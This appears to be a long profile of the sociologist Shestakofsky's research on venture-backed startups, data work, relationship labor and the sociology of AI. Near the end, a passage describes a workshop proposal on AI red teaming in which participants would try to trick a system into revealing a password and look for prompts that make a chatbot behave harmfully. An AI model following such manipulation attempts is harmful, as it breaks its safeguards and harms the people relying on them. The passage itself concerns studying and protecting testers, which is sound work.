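| Antitrust enforcers | Sue dominant technology companies | Smaller platforms would have more room |

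He also supports "exit to community," in which founders hand a company over to a trust, a cooperative or some other democratic body instead of selling it. Consumers can help a little, for instance by checking the scores the research group Fairwork gives platforms for their pay and conditions.

These measures would address AllDone's problems to very different degrees. Conditions on government grants would affect only the startups that take them. Closing the tax loophole for fund managers, which Shestakofsky calls a smaller tweak, would reduce their after-tax income, but they would still need that one enormous success. The labor measures come closest to addressing the split he saw at AllDone, though a crackdown on misclassification in the United States would do more for the ten agents in Nevada than for the 200 people in the Philippines.

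The Quebec funds are venture capital funds that answer to unions. They buy shares in startups and hope to profit, but they turn down firms that treat workers badly. If they work as Shestakofsky describes, a startup could sell shares to a fund without ending up like AllDone, depending on whom the investors answer to. He told Penn Today that none of these models will "slay Goliath," meaning conventional venture capital, by itself, but that together they could make room for other kinds of companies.

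### Reviews and objections

The book won the 2026 Max Weber Book Award from the American Sociological Association's section on organizations, occupations and work, and an honorable mention from the association's labor section in 2025. Recent reviews include one in *Contemporary Sociology* in November 2025 and another by Ngai Keung Chan (2026) in the *International Journal of Communication*.

Reviewers have mainly praised *Behind the Startup* for showing how investors' demands affect people's daily work. UC Press quotes the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, which called the book a "first-person glimpse" of this, and the *British Journal of Sociology*, whose reviewer found that Shestakofsky makes a convincing case that venture funding has "devastating consequences" for workers. That claim fits the Las Vegas agents much better than the contractors in the Philippines, many of whom valued their jobs.

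In an enthusiastic review, Schneider writes that the book shows more fully than any earlier work why platform startups keep betraying their ideals. He is not a neutral judge of the remedies, since he is a leading advocate of exit to community. But he also identifies gaps in the book. The sellers who found work through AllDone are comparatively absent, although the platform's changes directly affected their income. He also asks what conditions the alternatives would need to succeed, how widespread the pressures of venture capital are, and how they vary across settings.

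One company can't settle that last question, and AllDone was unusual: by Shestakofsky's own figures, only one startup in ten pays off as it did. At the other nine, the engineers' stock options may well end up worthless, leaving only salaries and benefits to separate them from the contractors. *Venture capital, the fetish of artificial intelligence, and the contradictions of making intangible assets* follows one of these more common startups, a health company called Babylon that promoted its chatbot as a "doctor in your pocket." Babylon attracted investors but collapsed without ever turning its valuation into profits.

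Chartbeat gives Shestakofsky a second case, at a later stage and in another business. *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2025) provides a broader test, using changes in an area's supply of venture money that plausibly had nothing to do with the local job market. More money led startups to hire more people, but the jobs ended sooner, and the people in them were more likely to leave venture-backed companies altogether within two years. This supports Shestakofsky's view that the funding itself affects work. However, Bai studied highly skilled workers, and those in science and engineering who joined during a boom advanced more slowly over the next two to five years. This group did best at AllDone, so the harm may extend further up the hierarchy than Shestakofsky suggests.

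It is harder to establish whether companies with other owners behave differently, because AllDone and Chartbeat both had venture capital. Shestakofsky told Au that researchers should ask how any firm makes its profit and for whom, since a company on the stock market faces different pressures from one that a private equity fund has bought with borrowed money. He and Petre also say that finance isn't the only thing that shapes technology. His examples of better companies are Craigslist, Amara and Up & Go, but those differ from AllDone in size, age and line of business as well as in ownership. Craigslist's founder also wanted a modest company from the start, and his values may explain both why it turned investors away and why it treats its users well. If so, founders matter more than the book's thesis allows.

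## What has he written and said about AI and data work, and with whom?

Before comparing AllDone with Chartbeat, Shestakofsky compared it with edX, a nonprofit startup that worked with universities to offer online courses to large numbers of students. His co-author was Shreeharsh Kelkar, a lecturer at UC Berkeley. Kelkar's MIT dissertation, *Platformizing higher education* (2016), followed the programmers, instructors and researchers involved in building software for such courses. Shestakofsky had already quoted Kelkar in his post for CASTAC, and Kelkar had joined the discussion below it.

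### Relationship labor

In *Making platforms work*, published in *Theory and Society* in 2020, Shestakofsky and Kelkar argue that research on how platforms govern their users leaves out the people at platform companies who talk to users. That research had mostly covered impersonal methods, such as ratings, rankings and rules that software applies to everyone. Shestakofsky and Kelkar call the work of talking to users relationship labor. Its purpose is to bring what users do and want into line with the company's interests.

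Relationship workers at both companies did two kinds of work. In account management, they dealt with individual users' concerns, as the agents around Las Vegas did when they phoned sellers about the new coins. In community management, they put users in touch with each other to work toward shared goals. The two companies relied on these methods to different degrees, which Shestakofsky and Kelkar trace to differences between the organizations. The companies also valued their relationship workers differently and gave them different places in the organization.

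Shestakofsky had previously described the Las Vegas agents' calls as emotional labor, a term that emphasizes the calls' effect on people's feelings. "Relationship labor" emphasizes how the calls secured users' consent to the company's rules. The article won the American Sociological Association's Star-Nelkin award in 2021.

Comparing two companies can't show which of their differences mattered. edX was a nonprofit, unlike AllDone, but its partners were also institutions with staff and reputations, while many of AllDone's sellers worked for themselves. A platform, nonprofit or not, might treat a university more carefully than a plumber.

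### The call for a sociology of AI

Shestakofsky and seven other scholars proposed a research agenda for their field in *Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence* (Joyce, Smith-Doerr et al., 2021). They called for more research on how AI affects inequality and on what it would take to change the institutions behind it. Kelly Joyce, a sociologist at Drexel University, was the lead author. Shestakofsky's curriculum vitae lists him as a shared third author. The names after the first two are in alphabetical order, so readers can't tell from the list who contributed which ideas.

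Joyce explained the argument to Storz in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Requires the Guidance of Sociology*, an article for Drexel's news service. She said that data about people is almost always also data about inequality. A ZIP code carries information about race and class because American neighborhoods are segregated, though a programmer may regard it as a neutral fact about where someone lives. Medical records also reflect inequality, because how well a patient recovers depends partly on money and on how doctors treat people like them. A system trained on such records learns that some groups do worse, treats the correlation as a cause, and reproduces the inequality in its decisions about new patients.

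Joyce thinks technology companies tend to look for bias in individuals, so they try to remove it from engineers' judgments or send engineers to sensitivity training. She and her co-authors want researchers to examine the institutions that produced the data, who pays for AI systems, and which organizations use them. The last two points are closest to Shestakofsky's own work on venture capital.

Joyce somewhat underestimates technical researchers, many of whom know perfectly well that a ZIP code can stand in for race. She and her colleagues cite, among other cases, an algorithm that recommended less health care for Black patients than for white patients with the same conditions. In 2019 the physician Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues found that a problem of this kind arose because the software predicted how much patients would cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than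 on equally sick white ones. Finding this error required knowing that access to care was unequal, which supports Joyce. But Obermeyer's team proposed a technical remedy, which was to have the software predict illness as well as cost. This could make the recommendations much fairer, though it would not change the unequal spending that caused the problem.

In 2022 the same eight scholars (Hoffman, Joyce and colleagues) published *Five Big Ideas About AI* in *Contexts*, the American Sociological Association's magazine for general readers. They describe what distinguishes the new sociology of AI and emphasize "intersectional" inequalities, those that arise where race, sex and class combine.

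The group also objects to how loosely people use the word "AI." Joyce told Storz that the word's vagueness helps promoters make promises they can't back up with evidence. Shestakofsky similarly called the definition "ambiguous, contested, and ever-changing" in Omnia's *The Social Structures That Shape AI*.

### Family, love and gratitude

Researchers use "data work" to mean the collecting, labeling, checking and cleaning that AI systems depend on. The matchers in the Philippines did this work for AllDone, since their decisions later trained the software that took over from them. *Cleaning up data work* (2024), which Shestakofsky wrote alone for the journal *Big Data & Society*, is about how the matchers and their managers justified this tedious, poorly paid work to themselves and each other. He draws on theories of "relational work," the effort people put into defining a relationship and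 deciding which payments and manners suit it.

Shestakofsky writes in his dissertation that, before his first day, the founders sent him an e-mail saying that AllDone was a professional sports team, "not a family." The e-mail linked to a guide for new employees, which linked to the Philippine team's website. There he read that AllDone was a community and a family whose members loved their jobs.

This style began more or less by accident. The team's first member was its general manager, whom Shestakofsky calls Veronica. The founders needed a proofreader in the company's first months and found her through oDesk, a website for hiring freelancers. She had asked for 90 percent less than the American applicants. Early on, she was mortified when a new hire filled e-mails to colleagues with emoticons and exclamation points. But Carter, the co-founder who oversaw the team, loved them. He helped the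 Philippine managers write down a set of "family values" and encouraged them to imitate Zappos, an online retailer known for its cheerful office culture.

When managers flew in from San Francisco, they held parties in one city after another instead of business meetings. They went sightseeing and picked strawberries with the workers, and mostly avoided asking them about their jobs. In his speeches, Carter thanked the workers and told them in Tagalog that he loved them. The workers greeted the managers at airports with banners showing the visitors' names and faces, and gave them handmade scrapbooks when they left. Someone texted Carter that, for many on the team, just seeing him in person was a dream come true.

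The workers were drawing attention to a difference in rank that the managers were playing down. This made Shestakofsky uncomfortable at the time, but he later saw it as a reasonable strategy for people who depended on a foreign employer. The Philippines, like many former colonies, has a long tradition of patron-client ties, in which a powerful person who accepts loyalty owes protection in return. By thanking Carter as a benefactor, the workers gave him a reason to protect them.

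Both the managers and the workers got something from this. The managers had a dependable team, with only a handful of the 200 contractors leaving in a typical month. In an anonymous company survey, workers rated their willingness to recommend AllDone to a friend at 9.5 out of 10. The managers also felt less guilty. After one trip, Carter wrote to the San Francisco staff about being thanked by people who wrote "thousands of blurbs for $2.50/hr," and said that nothing would satisfy him more than employing thousands of people like them.

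The workers gained some prestige from working for an American company, and a claim on their bosses. Shestakofsky thinks the affection built up during the visits was an important reason executives tried to find the matchers new jobs when software threatened to replace them. That seems plausible, though AllDone was growing so fast that it might have kept most of them anyway.

It is hard to tell how much of the workers' loyalty came from the talk of family, because for many of them the job itself was better than the alternatives. Call centers in the Philippines usually ran from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., and some commutes took two hours. One worker, Malinda, had trained as a nurse but couldn't find nursing work and had spent three years in a call center. At AllDone she started work at home at 3 a.m. and fitted the rest of her hours around her children's meals. Shestakofsky, who spent only 31 days in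 the Philippines and couldn't follow conversations in Tagalog, doesn't try to judge how sincere the workers' displays of love were.

The workers did have complaints. AllDone gave them no proof of employment to show a bank and paid nothing into their social security accounts. Many found the tasks boring, some got fewer hours than they had expected, and others asked for a share in the company. Veronica eventually lost her post to a more experienced manager and became "director of culture," which made her unhappy. Carter then encouraged her to leave for an MBA abroad, which the company paid for. He later cited her in speeches as an example of how AllDone made workers' dreams come true, without mentioning that he and his colleagues had replaced her.

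### Can companies organize data work better?

In the conclusion of his dissertation, Shestakofsky compares AllDone's Philippine team with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both groups processed routine information, and the median worker in each earned about $2 an hour. But software managed the Mechanical Turk workers, who dealt with each client briefly and remotely and had little security. AllDone's contractors had human managers and lasting jobs, and they identified with the company.

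He concludes that companies can organize data work in ways that treat workers with more dignity and still get what they need. AllDone got accurate results and could move workers to a new task quickly because they stayed. He adds that AllDone's arrangement was no utopia and might not suit every company that uses Mechanical Turk.

The wage comparison is less informative than it looks. Many people on Mechanical Turk live in the United States, where $2 an hour is far below the minimum wage, while most of AllDone's workers thought they were well paid by local standards. Some of their contentment may have come from where they lived rather than how AllDone treated them. If so, a company that copied AllDone's methods but paid Americans the same wage would probably have less contented workers.

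He is more guarded in *Cleaning up data work*, where he argues that the close relationships that helped AllDone get reliable data also hid and helped preserve vast inequalities. Replacing anonymous tasks with a friendly team isn't enough to improve data work, because the friendliness can make it harder for workers to ask for more money.

Bonnie Nardi, an anthropologist who studies technology, had objected more bluntly in the comments on his CASTAC post. She worried that he was too accepting of low-paid jobs that contribute to a race to the bottom. Without a guaranteed basic income, she wrote, digital piecework benefits capitalism but not workers or society. She considered AllDone an example of "heteromation," her term for systems that rely on people to do essential tasks for little or no pay.

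Shestakofsky replied that he shared her concern about American workers' wages and security, and had cut a passage on government policy for lack of space. He suggested more public spending to create jobs, shorter workweeks, or a guaranteed minimum income. The discussion ends with Kelkar asking which groups would fight for any of this, and pointing out that unions had nearly disappeared from American private companies and that much of the public was hostile even to universal health care. The proposals in *Behind the Startup* answer Kelkar better, since they at least identify cities, unions and regulators that could act. But neither Nardi nor Shestakofsky said what AllDone should have paid in the Philippines, where most of the workers in question lived.

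### The people who test AI systems

AI developers also depend on red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave so that the developer can fix its weaknesses before someone exploits them. A tester might try to get a chatbot to produce racist text or reveal a secret. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) proposed a one-day workshop about these testers for a conference on collaborative computing in November 2024. Shestakofsky was one of the 12 organizers, and the workshop is his closest contact with AI safety research.

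The organizers came from universities and industry. They included Lama Ahmad, who led red teaming at OpenAI, and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team. Another was Mary Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research who had commented on Shestakofsky's dissertation project. In 2019 he had reviewed *Ghost Work*, her book with Siddharth Suri about the hidden workers behind online services.

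Zhang and colleagues point out that companies' testers include employees, outside experts, volunteers and crowd workers, and that nondisclosure agreements hide much of what they do. The choice of testers matters for safety because a narrow group may miss harms that other people would notice. It also affects who has to read the hateful material that testers provoke. Earlier studies found that repeated exposure to such content harmed the mental health of social media moderators. The organizers wanted to know how companies recruit testers, what power the testers have, and what would protect them. They cite *Behind the Startup* as research on inequality within technology companies.

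The paper is a plan for a workshop, so it offers good questions but no findings. Participants would start by red teaming AI systems themselves. They would try to trick a system called Gandalf into giving up a password, then look for prompts that made a popular chatbot behave harmfully. Small groups would then draft a research agenda or a set of tools for people who red team for a living.

In May 2024, Shestakofsky spoke at a workshop held by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies. He spoke about the visibility of "data enrichment" work, an industry term for labeling and checking data. By September, he had an article forthcoming in the *Journal of Applied Behavioral Science*, "Relationships That Matter: Four Perspectives on AI, Work, and Organizations." He and the sociologist Devika Narayan contributed equally to it, according to his curriculum vitae. He and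 Chelsea Wahl were also writing a paper about the grocery delivery company Instacart.

### What he has said in public

Shestakofsky's main message to general audiences is that people decide how AI affects work. During the pandemic, he told Omnia that it was "a fallacy" to think AI will advance in one direction whether we like it or not and leave workers with little of the benefit. He cited worker-owned platforms as a source of hope. But people don't have an equal say in such decisions. At AllDone, executives and engineers decided what to automate.

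He has also often drawn attention to people whose work is mistaken for that of software. His examples in the post for CASTAC include online contractors who rated search results for Google, and viewers who helped Netflix sort its catalog into nearly 77,000 narrow genres. In April 2024 the Seattle radio station KUOW quoted Shestakofsky in a story about Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops, where customers leave without stopping at a checkout. In the headline, KUOW asked whether the shops ran on AI or on hundreds of underpaid workers in India.

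His policy brief for the Scholars Strategy Network is about workers who lose out as software spreads. He expected clerical and factory jobs to decline, and many of the people who lost them to compete for low-paid work in kitchens, cleaning and care. He therefore thought many workers would benefit from a higher minimum wage, and suggested expanding the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings. He also raised the possibility of a guaranteed minimum income for everyone, and better training and certificates for people without degrees. AI can now do much of the professional work he considered fairly safe, which seems to strengthen the case for supporting incomes and weaken the case for training people to do that work.

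In his dissertation, Shestakofsky proposes that regulators require employers to report their use of online contractors, because workers hired through platforms are invisible both to the governments that regulate labor markets and to the people who use the software. He also suggests stopping those platforms from getting around minimum wage and discrimination laws.

A reporting rule would be fairly easy to implement and would help settle arguments about how much human work goes into a supposedly automated service. Under such a rule, AllDone would have had to disclose that most of its workforce was in the Philippines. Enforcing a minimum wage would be harder. American wage law doesn't cover work done in Manila, and AllDone wasn't subject to Philippine law, so the two governments would have to agree on whose rules applied before most of its workers got a raise.
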